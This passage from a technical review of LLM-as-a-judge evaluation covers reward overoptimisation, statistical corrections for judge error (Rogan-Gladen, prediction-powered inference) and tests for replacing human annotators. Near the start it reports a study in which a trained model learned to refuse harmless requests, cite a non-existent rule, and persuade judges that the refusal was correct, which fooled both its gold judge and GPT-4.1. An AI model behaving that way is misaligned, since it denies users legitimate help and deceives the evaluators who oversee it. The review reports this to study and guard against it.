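| 4 billion, reasons but learned only from the scores | 0.85 | Overoptimisation |

Although the reasoning judges succeeded by the rules of the simulation, Liu and colleagues found that the most successful system, built on Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to refuse harmless requests, claim that a rule forbade them, and assure the judge that the refusal was correct. It did this consistently in the roughly 100 outputs they inspected. They rewrote the gold judge's prompt several times to warn against the trick, but the warnings didn't work.

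The trick also worked on a judge not used in the training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 picked this system's answers over those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which ranked the system above Gemini 2.5. Both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 come from OpenAI, so they may share a weakness. The systems built on the other two chat models scored lower on the benchmark.

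In 2022, Gao and colleagues considered this kind of active manipulation beyond their models. In their experiments, overoptimisation showed up as a falling gold score. Here the gold judge itself was manipulated, so the gold score rose and did not reveal the problem.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a gold judge for creative writing. They trained a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, counting the story with more votes as preferred. The judge gives its verdict without reasoning, and it matched the votes on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs. They used its verdicts as labels to train smaller Qwen3 judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and then used those judges to train Qwen3 models to write stories.

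On a fixed set of stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the answer-only judges did at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the story writer trained by an answer-only judge reached a higher peak in the gold judge's ratings. The average lead over all eight was 126 points, or odds of about two to one, although the statistical interval excluded zero in only five cases. Further training raised one reasoning judge's accuracy from 79.2% to 82.3%, but the earlier version produced better writers.

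One run shows overoptimisation clearly. Between steps 320 and 460, the writer's rating from the reasoning judge used to train it rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501.

Raychev and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their gold judge. It belongs to the same model family as the small judges and the writers, and it gives answer-only verdicts, as the winning judges do. On unfamiliar stories, trained judges might revert to the preferences of the Qwen3 models they started from. Part of the measured advantage could then come from preferences they share with the gold judge and have little to do with good writing. Raychev and colleagues say their data can't test this hypothesis.

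A second judge, Qwen3-235B, compared 80 pairs of stories from two of the eight comparisons. Going by the gold ratings, the writer trained by an answer-only judge should win about 69% of the time in one comparison and 82% in the other. Qwen3-235B preferred that writer in 17 of 40 pairs and 25 of 40, or 52.5% overall, with a margin of error of about 11 points. This neither confirms the advantage nor rules out a smaller one. Qwen3-235B is also an answer-only Qwen3 model, so even a clear result would have been weak support.

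The two studies may conflict because, in each, the small judge that worked more like the gold judge was better for training. Reasoning judges were better in the study by Liu and colleagues, whose gold judge reasons, while answer-only judges were usually better in the study by Raychev and colleagues, whose gold judge doesn't. This explanation fits another result from the first study, where reasoning judges lost their advantage if they had not learned from the gold judge's own reasoning. It is still only a guess, because the studies also differ in their tasks and training methods, but it would be easy to test by repeating either experiment with the other kind of gold judge. Until someone does, neither result is a good reason to choose or avoid a reasoning judge.

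### Is any consistent signal good enough?

*STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026) argues that it doesn't matter whether the judge resembles people, because its method works with whatever preferences it is given. The method is a tool for controlling how a language model writes. At each step, the tool picks a move, such as giving an example or discussing the success of existing bans, and forces the model to follow it. Every finished text therefore comes with a record of the moves used to write it.

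Bamberger and colleagues had a model write thousands of persuasive arguments on five topics, and three LLM judges compared the arguments in pairs. A regression then predicted an argument's rank from its moves. For every topic and every judge, the predictions were better when the regression used the order and combination of the moves than when it used only which moves occurred. Bamberger and colleagues write that this finding holds for "any consistent preference signal" and that the method would remain valid even if the judge matched people poorly.

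This is right about the method. A regression can recover what a judge rewards, whether the verdicts come from a model or from people. But "any" is too strong for the finding. A judge that always picks the longer argument is perfectly consistent, and with that judge the order of moves would matter only through length. The same pattern in three LLM judges is reasonable evidence that LLM judges in general respond to order, but it leaves open whether people do.

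Treating a judge's verdicts as the truth matters most when someone uses them to estimate which moves make an argument effective. Those estimates describe what the judge prefers, and they apply to people only if the judge's errors are unrelated to the moves. Bamberger and colleagues controlled for length, one known problem, in every regression. Other preferences that LLM judges share, such as a liking for an authoritative tone, could still be mistaken for persuasiveness.

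The study also included a human check, with 288 participants and 50 pairs of arguments about a ban on single-use plastics. The judge, GPT-5-mini, picked the majority's choice in 72% of the pairs. Each pair had nearly 60 votes, so the majorities are fairly reliable, but with only 50 pairs the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 83%. The judge also matched the group at least as well as an individual participant did in 84.1% of comparisons. That is less impressive than it sounds, because two participants agreed with each other only 56% of the time.

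This supports using GPT-5-mini to guess which of two arguments about plastics most people will prefer. It doesn't test the regression, since 50 pairs are too few to estimate the effect of each move from human votes. It also doesn't cover the last experiment, in which arguments built from new combinations of moves selected by the regression won 78.7% of comparisons with randomly chosen ones. Selecting arguments by predicted score mildly optimises against the judge, and it will favour moves that the judge scores too highly as well as moves that do persuade people.

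### Checks before treating verdicts as the truth

The following checks are cheap compared with the experiments they protect.

1. Keep the gold judge independent of whatever it is supposed to rank. It should come from a different developer than the small judges and the systems they train, and it should not share its training labels or verdict format with only one side of the comparison. If independence isn't possible, repeat the main comparison with a gold judge of another kind and see whether the winner changes.

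2. Give simulated labels about as much noise as human ones. This takes a few hundred comparisons with several votes each, enough to measure how often one person departs from the majority. Run the experiment with and without the noise. If overoptimisation appears only in the noisy version, expect it with people.

3. Score the final systems with a second judge that had no influence on the training. In their translation experiments, Chen and colleagues used an automatic metric called BLEURT both to choose training pairs and to score the results. The system with the highest BLEURT score on Chinese-to-English translation (67.7, up from 61.6 before training) wrote translations about three times as long as they should have been. A second metric, COMET, exposed the failure by dropping from 77.9 to 70.2. Simple counts help as well. Raychev and colleagues found that in one of their top-rated systems,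 94% of the stories opened with the same line.

4. Have people look at the outputs, especially those from the end of training, since a judge that was accurate on ordinary answers may fail on optimised ones. Reading a few dozen answers would have been enough to catch the refusals that fooled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. For an analysis of what people like, collect votes on the particular feature in question and compare its effect in those votes with its effect in the judge's labels. In the case of the worked examples, 200 human votes would put their win rate at about 50%, give or take seven points, and the judge's 80% would be plainly wrong.

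## Checking a judge against a human sample and correcting the result

A few hundred human votes can reveal that a judge is misleading. If the votes come from a random sample of the data under study, researchers can also use them to correct the judge's figures and estimate how uncertain the corrected figures are. Corrections that use no human labels, such as the length adjustments described earlier, rely on assumptions about what people want.

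The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw comparisons at random from the data to be analysed, and have people from the population of interest vote on them. An older dataset is a risky substitute, because the judge may make different errors there.
2. Run the judge on the same comparisons with the same prompt. Count how often it matches people when they prefer system A and, separately, how often it matches them when they prefer system B.
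3. Use these counts to correct the judge's figure for the whole dataset.
4. Report the corrected figure with a confidence interval, along with the raw figure and the counts. The interval has to cover the uncertainty in the human sample as well as in the judge's verdicts.

One vote per comparison is enough. For a fixed number of votes, single votes on many comparisons give a more precise average than several votes on each of a few. Taking the majority of several votes on each comparison also changes what is being estimated. If 55% of people prefer A in each comparison, A wins 55% of single votes but 57.5% of three-vote majorities.

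### How a judge's errors change a win rate

Let w be A's true win rate, the share of human votes that go to A. Let s be the probability that the judge picks A when the person picked A, and t the probability that it picks B when the person picked B. The judge can pick A either by being right about a vote for A, which happens with probability w·s, or by being wrong about a vote for B, which happens with probability (1 − w)(1 − t). The win rate it reports is therefore, on average,

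observed win rate = w·s + (1 − w)(1 − t)

If a judge has s = t = 0.7 and A truly wins 55% of votes, the judge picks A in 0.55 × 0.7 + 0.45 × 0.3 = 52% of comparisons. A's lead shrinks from ten points to four.

A lopsided judge might have s = 0.8 and t = 0.6, perhaps because A writes in a style that the judge favors. If A truly wins 45% of votes, this judge picks A in 0.45 × 0.8 + 0.55 × 0.4, or 58%, of comparisons, so the losing system appears to win comfortably. The symmetric judge agrees with 70% of votes and the lopsided one with 69%, so their agreement rates don't show that the lopsided judge has reversed the result.

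*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the raw figure is too high when the true one is below (1 − t)/(2 − s − t), and too low when it is above. For the symmetric judge this threshold is 50%, so its errors move every result towards an even split. For the lopsided judge it is 67%, so that judge overstates A's share of the votes whenever the true share is below two thirds.

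Solving the formula for w gives the correction:

w = (observed + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

This is (0.52 + 0.7 − 1)/0.4, or 55%, for the symmetric judge and (0.58 + 0.6 − 1)/0.4, or 45%, for the lopsided one. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The denominator, s + t − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the votes, and then no correction is possible.

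### What the correction costs in precision

In practice s and t are estimates. Suppose the lopsided judge labels 10,000 comparisons and picks A in 58% of them. People and the judge both label another 200, drawn at random from the same data:

| | Judge picks A | Judge picks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person picks A | 74 | 18 | 92 |
| Person picks B | 44 | 64 | 108 |
| Total | 118 | 82 | 200 |

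The estimate of s is 74/92, or 80.4%, and the estimate of t is 64/108, or 59.3%. The corrected win rate is 43.5%, close to the true 45%. But its uncertainty is large. With n comparisons that only the judge labelled, and with m(A) and m(B) human votes for each system, the variance that Lee and colleagues use is

[o(1 − o)/n + w²·s(1 − s)/m(A) + (1 − w)²·t(1 − t)/m(B)] / (s + t − 1)²

where o is the observed win rate. Here the standard error is 8.2 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 27% to 60% and doesn't settle which system is better. Almost all of this comes from the 200 human votes, and labelling a million more comparisons with the judge would hardly help.

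The human votes alone give a much better estimate. People picked A in 92 of 200 cases, or 46%, with a standard error of 3.5 points. The error-rate correction used those votes only to estimate the judge's error rates, not to measure directly how often people prefer A. Even with unlimited judge labels, the correction is more precise than the plain human average only if the judge is right more than about 85% of the time, assuming that votes are evenly split and the judge's errors are symmetric.

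The corrected figure can also be less accurate than the raw one. The symmetric judge's 52% was only three points from the truth, and correcting it with 200 votes would add a standard error of about eight points. However, nobody knows in advance that the raw error is so small.

The correction is more useful when the human sample has a different balance of winners from the full dataset. Suppose a researcher checks the lopsided judge on comparisons that people split evenly between A and B. The judge picks A in 60% of them, ten points more than people do. Subtracting ten points from the 58% for the full dataset would give 48%, while the formula with s and t still gives 45%. Lee and colleagues prefer the formula for this reason, but it requires s and t to be the same in the human sample and the full dataset, which is often doubtful.

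They also suggest collecting a small pilot sample to find out whether s or t needs more labels, then dividing the rest of the budget accordingly. This is easier when experts mark answers as correct or incorrect than when people vote for the answer they prefer, because a researcher can't know a person's preference before they vote.

### When the error rates differ between systems

Measuring s and t once and reusing them for every new system saves a lot of labelling, but it can make the estimate worse because the judge's accuracy can change between systems. Suppose a company compares its models with a fixed baseline, and the judge has s = t = 0.7 on an old model. A new model writes longer answers, and for these the judge has s = 0.8 and t = 0.6. The new model truly wins 45% of votes, but the judge picks it 58% of the time. If the company corrects this figure with the old model's s and t, it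 gets (0.58 + 0.7 − 1)/0.4, or 70%. This is 25 points too high, compared with 13 points for the uncorrected figure.

The different error rates shift the observed win rate by ten points, and dividing by J, which is 0.4, turns that into a 25-point error. A weaker judge would have a smaller J, so the same shift would produce a larger error.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found this kind of failure in real data. Two judges marked answers to biology and maths questions from two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology, Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, while Gemma 4 31B had 0.18 and 0.53. The maths figures were higher and closer together. In the biology test, using one set of error rates for both models produced a confidently negative estimate of the difference between them when the true difference was positive.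 The questions had known answers, so the size of the problem may differ for preferences, but the algebra does not depend on the kind of label.

In simulations where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction was further from the truth than the raw judge. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference between them, with confidence intervals, before relying on a corrected comparison. This check is a sensible minimum, but it would not reveal the company's mistake above, since J is 0.4 for both of its models. Fiedler accepts that similar values of J are necessary but not sufficient. Comparing s and t separately between models is safer and takes no extra labels.

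So each system normally needs its own human sample. Fiedler computes the confidence interval with the bootstrap, which repeats the whole calculation on many random resamples of the data. The resampling has to follow the design of the study. For example, if two systems answered the same prompts, their results for each prompt should be resampled together.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't need s and t at all. It starts with the judge's average on all the data and adds the average gap between people and the judge on the human sample:

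estimate = judge's average on all the data + average of (human vote − judge's vote) on the sample

A vote for A counts as 1 and a vote for B as 0. In the sample of 200, people picked A 46% of the time and the judge picked it 59% of the time, a gap of −13 points. The corrected estimate is 58% minus 13 points, or 45%. If the sample is random, this estimate is unbiased no matter how bad the judge is.

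Its standard error is 3.9 points, which is much lower than 8.2 but slightly higher than the 3.5 from ignoring the judge. The gap is 0 when the person and the judge agree and 1 or −1 when they don't, so a judge that often disagrees with people adds more noise than it removes.

The weighted version, often called PPI++, relies on the judge only as much as it deserves:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on all the data − judge's average on the sample)

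With λ = 0, this estimate is the human average, and with λ = 1 it is plain PPI. When judge labels are plentiful, the best λ is roughly the covariance between human and judge votes divided by the variance of the judge's votes. Here λ is 0.40, so the estimate is 46% + 0.4 × (58% − 59%), or 45.6%, with a standard error of 3.2 points. It is slightly below the human average because the judge picks A a little more often in the sample (59%) than in the full dataset (58%).

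A simple case shows what a judge is worth. Suppose votes split evenly, the judge is right with probability q whichever system people prefer, and judge labels are unlimited. A human vote has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, and its correlation with the judge's vote is 2q − 1. The variance per human label is then

0.25 × (1 + λ² − 2λ(2q − 1))

For plain PPI this equals 1 − q. The best λ, 2q − 1, reduces it to q(1 − q). For the error-rate correction, the variance formula given earlier becomes q(1 − q)/(2q − 1)².

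| Method | 70% judge | 85% judge |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Error-rate correction | 1.31 | 0.26 |
| Plain PPI | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Weighted PPI | 0.21 | 0.13 |

Plain prediction-powered inference (PPI) gives a less precise estimate than human labels alone when the judge agrees with people 70% of the time, and helps only when agreement is above 75%. The weighted version can't do worse than human labels alone if the weight λ is set correctly. With an 85% judge, it makes 100 human labels as precise as about 196 used alone. Estimating a win rate to within five points either way takes about 384 human votes without a judge, 323 with the weighted version and a 70% judge, and 196 with an 85% judge.

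*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two families of methods more generally and gives conditions under which PPI-style estimates have strictly lower variance than error-rate corrections. Weighted PPI is the better default when the human sample is a random sample of the data being analysed. The error-rate formula is still worth calculating because s and t show which system the judge favours.

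### How many human labels a judge can save

The 85% judge roughly doubled the value of each vote. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) ask whether a more sophisticated method could do much better. People often quote the paper's subtitle, "LLM as Judge won't beat twice the data", without the conditions under which it holds.

The paper contains two limits. One covers every unbiased method that uses a random sample with both human and judge labels, plus a separate random set with judge labels only, where both kinds of label are yes-or-no and the method doesn't model how the labels depend on the prompt. No such method can beat weighted PPI with the best λ. If ρ is the correlation between human and judge labels, a judge can multiply the value of the human labels by at most

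1 / (1 − ρ²)

More judge labels can't raise this limit. It is 1.19 for the 70% judge in the table and 1.96 for the 85% one.

The factor of two comes from a further theorem, which also requires the judge's agreement with people to be at least 50% and no higher than the evaluated system's own score. Then ρ² is at most 0.5, and the judge can at most double the value of the labels. Dorner and colleagues are concerned with a new model that is better at a task than its judge, such as one that answers 90% of questions correctly while the judge grades 85% of its answers correctly.

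Win rates usually don't meet that condition. When two systems are evenly matched, the evaluated system's score is 50%, and any useful judge agrees with people more often than that. For close comparisons, the limit is therefore 1/(1 − ρ²). The 85% judge still falls just short of doubling the effective number of labels, but a 90% judge would multiply it by 2.8 under the same assumptions.

Disagreement between people is probably a tighter constraint on preference data. In the mixed test set described earlier (half the comparisons split 95/5 and half 60/40), the agreement ceiling was 77.5%. If A and B are equally popular overall, using a judge at that ceiling is equivalent to collecting 43 extra human votes for every 100. A judge with the 67% agreement that current models reached on DSArena would add the equivalent of about 13.

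A judge that gave correct probabilities, such as 95% or 60%, instead of only naming a winner would be worth 1.74 times the labels on the same test set. Dorner and colleagues also found that using a judge's probabilities consistently increased the savings in labels on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. This is a practical reason to train a small judge on individual votes and keep its probabilities.

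On MT-Bench, using GPT-4 as the judge could at best nearly double the value of the human labels for some systems, and could not fully double it for any. On MMLU, a judge could more than double it only when a leading model judged a much weaker one, and the best possible gain was often far smaller. Dorner and colleagues mention ways round the limit, including tasks that are much easier to judge than to do, specialised judges, and sampling separately from different groups of items. When they tested sampling by group on leading models, adding a judge still rarely more than doubled the value of the human labels, compared with sampling by group without one.

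High agreement with people doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of human labels needed. Suppose people prefer A in 90% of comparisons, and a judge picks A 90% of the time at random without reading the answers. It agrees with people 82% of the time and reports the right win rate, but its choices contain no information that PPI can use. Agreement also limits bias only loosely. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with agreement r can misstate a score by up to 1 − r in either direction. In the worst case, a judge with 85% agreement could put two systems in the wrong order even when their true scores differ by nearly 30 points.

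### Testing whether a judge can replace a person

Sometimes a researcher wants to label a dataset rather than estimate one number, and needs to know whether the judge can replace an annotator. Two statistical tests give a yes-or-no answer.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, require at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items. The test holds out each annotator in turn and checks, item by item, whether the judge or that person agrees better with the remaining annotators. Human labour is expensive, so the test lets the judge do worse than the person by a margin ε. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The judge "beats" an annotator if any shortfall is smaller than ε with statistical confidence, after an adjustment for testing several annotators. It passes if it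 beats at least half of them.

The margin can decide the result. Suppose that on 100 items the judge does better than an annotator on 10, worse on 15 and equally well on 75. The judge's shortfall is 0.05, with a standard error of about 0.05. The judge clearly beats this annotator with a margin of 0.2 but not with a margin of 0.1. Researchers should therefore choose the margin before they see the data.

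Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and on all but MT-Bench at least one model passed with some form of prompting. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o matched the majority label 68% of the time but did not beat any of the three experts in the main test. It could fail despite the well-known finding that GPT-4 agrees with experts as often as they agree with one another, because the test requires statistical proof and the MT-Bench data were limited. There were only 120 comparisons with about two votes each, so a held-out expert was usually compared with just one other person. When people disagree a lot, even a good judge is likely to fail. A judge that fails may therefore still be adequate, though the case for replacing people with it is unproven.

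The test also requires each annotator to label a good share of the items, which rules out sites like Chatbot Arena, where most visitors vote only a few times. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a later version by a team that includes all three creators of the original, removes this requirement. It needs at least three human labels per item, but it doesn't matter who gives them.

Their test repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each and replaces one with the judge's label. It then compares Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement, for the all-human and mixed panels. By default, the replacement may increase disagreement (one minus alpha) by up to a tenth. If the human alpha is 0.40, disagreement is 0.60 and may rise by 0.06, so the mixed panel's alpha has to stay above 0.34. The judge passes if the mixed panel stays within this margin in at least 95%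 of the resamples.

In simulations with 100 items, the test accepted 88% of judges that were more accurate than the simulated people, and with 200 items it accepted 98%. It accepted fewer than 5% of the less accurate ones. At the same rate of false acceptances, it accepted more good judges than the original test. On one real dataset, a set of small photographs with known correct labels, the test accepted eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

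Across 20 datasets and 18 models, judges passed in 71 of 201 cases with a standard prompt and in 95 with the best prompt for each. The task mattered most. Every judge passed the restaurant review task, but none passed the persuasiveness task, where the human alpha was 0.31 and replacing one person with Gemini 3.1 Pro cut it to 0.06.

The test is least reliable on data where people hardly agree. If the human alpha is 0.05, the margin is 0.095, so a mixed panel could pass with an alpha below zero, which is worse than chance. In the simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once the human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when the human alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fall below that, though MultiPref reaches 0.28. A researcher working on preferences should therefore check the human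 alpha before looking at the test result.

A judge can also pass if it agrees with only the larger of two groups of annotators. Omar and colleagues offer one variant that tests each group separately and another that fails judges that make the labels too uniform.

Neither test checks whether a judge's win rate is accurate, and a judge's consistent biases don't cancel out in a win rate. The lopsided judge agrees with 69% of votes. If two people agree only 65% of the time, that judge could well pass as a replacement for one of them and still pick the wrong winner. A study that reports a win rate needs the correction whether or not its judge has passed a test. A judge that fails can still make a PPI estimate a little more precise.

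### Getting more from the same human votes

Several recent methods try to reduce the number of human labels further. They differ in what they assume in return.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses constrained maximum likelihood. This method looks for the true rate and judge error rates that together best explain all the human and judge labels, considering only error rates inside a 75% interval calculated from the human sample. In the example of 200 votes, the judge matched 74 of the 92 people who picked A, so the method would consider only values of s between about 75% and 85%.

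The bounds stop a small sample from producing wild estimates. On two real tasks, estimating how often a classifier makes mistakes and how often a chatbot gives unsafe answers, the mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with the competing methods. Grouping the items by the judge's confidence and applying the method within each group lowered the error by up to about 30%, mostly when human labels were scarce. Because mean squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, the largest reductions are equivalent to having about 10% and 43% more human labels.

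The method introduces some bias. A 75% interval will miss the true value about one time in four, and if the bounds are wrong and stay fixed, more data can't remove the resulting error. The mathematical analysis covers only fixed values for the error rates, not intervals estimated from votes that the method then reuses. Neither task involved preferences. The method looks worth trying for a study with a few dozen human labels, but with several hundred, weighted PPI is simpler and avoids this risk of bias.

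*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) presents DMLRank, a method for ranking systems on leaderboards. Bradley-Terry rankings can be biased when preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry formula, so DMLRank defines each system's score directly from the probabilities that people prefer it to each of the others. The simplest such score is the system's average win rate against all opponents. A machine-learning model estimates the probabilities for each prompt, and an LLM judge's verdicts can be an input to these estimates or serve as the estimates themselves. DMLRank then uses the human votes to correct the scores, much as PPI does.

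The ranking can be right even if the judge is inaccurate, but a better judge makes the confidence intervals narrower. The method requires that every pair of systems has some chance of getting a human vote, and that, for a given prompt, this chance doesn't depend on which answer people would prefer. A site that collected votes mainly from users annoyed by one of the answers would break the second requirement. If the researcher trains the prediction model on the same votes used to correct it, cross-fitting keeps memorised votes from hiding the model's errors.

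Frauen and colleagues also derive a rule for choosing which comparisons people should label, so that the intervals are as narrow as possible for the number of labels available. The basic idea is an older rule from survey sampling, which gives more labels to groups whose votes vary more. Suppose a judge can tell the 95/5 comparisons in the mixed test set from the 60/40 ones. Votes on the 60/40 comparisons vary more than twice as much (a standard deviation of 0.49 against 0.22), so they should get about 69% of the labels. This lowers the variance of the overall average by 13% compared with dividing the labels equally. The analysis then has to weight each group by its share of the data. If people labeled only the comparisons on which a judge is unsure, as in the routing scheme described earlier, there would be no way to discover that the judge is confidently wrong on the others.

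*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) chooses items for a different purpose, which is to estimate how well a judge's scores correlate with people's. Several other language models first score every item. The method then draws 20 random subsets and calculates how well the judge correlates with the other models in each one. People label the subset whose correlation is closest to that of the full dataset. The idea is that a subset typical of the judge's agreement with other models will also be typical of its agreement with people.

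Across 15 datasets and four measures of correlation, this method reduced the average error by 18.7% compared with a random subset, and it reached the same accuracy with 32.5% fewer human labels. On a medical dataset that needed expert annotators, Unell and colleagues estimated that it saved about $1,042. Unlike random sampling, the method doesn't guarantee an unbiased estimate, and its main assumption fails if language models share a preference that people don't have, as seven of eight did in *LLMAdBench*. It also estimates the judge's reliability, not a system's win rate. It suits someone choosing between judges for a scoring task on a small budget, but the final result still needs a random sample.

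A cruder approach, used in *SLMEval* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025), is to multiply a small judge's scores by a weight for each system, estimated from a small set of human preferences. On recommendations written for users of a to-do list app, the resulting ranking of systems had a correlation of 0.57 with the human ranking, while a well-known GPT-4-based method had a negative correlation. But the weights are estimates of how much people like each system, so part of the 0.57 comes directly from the human votes. It is worth also ranking the systems from those votes alone, to see whether the judge adds anything.
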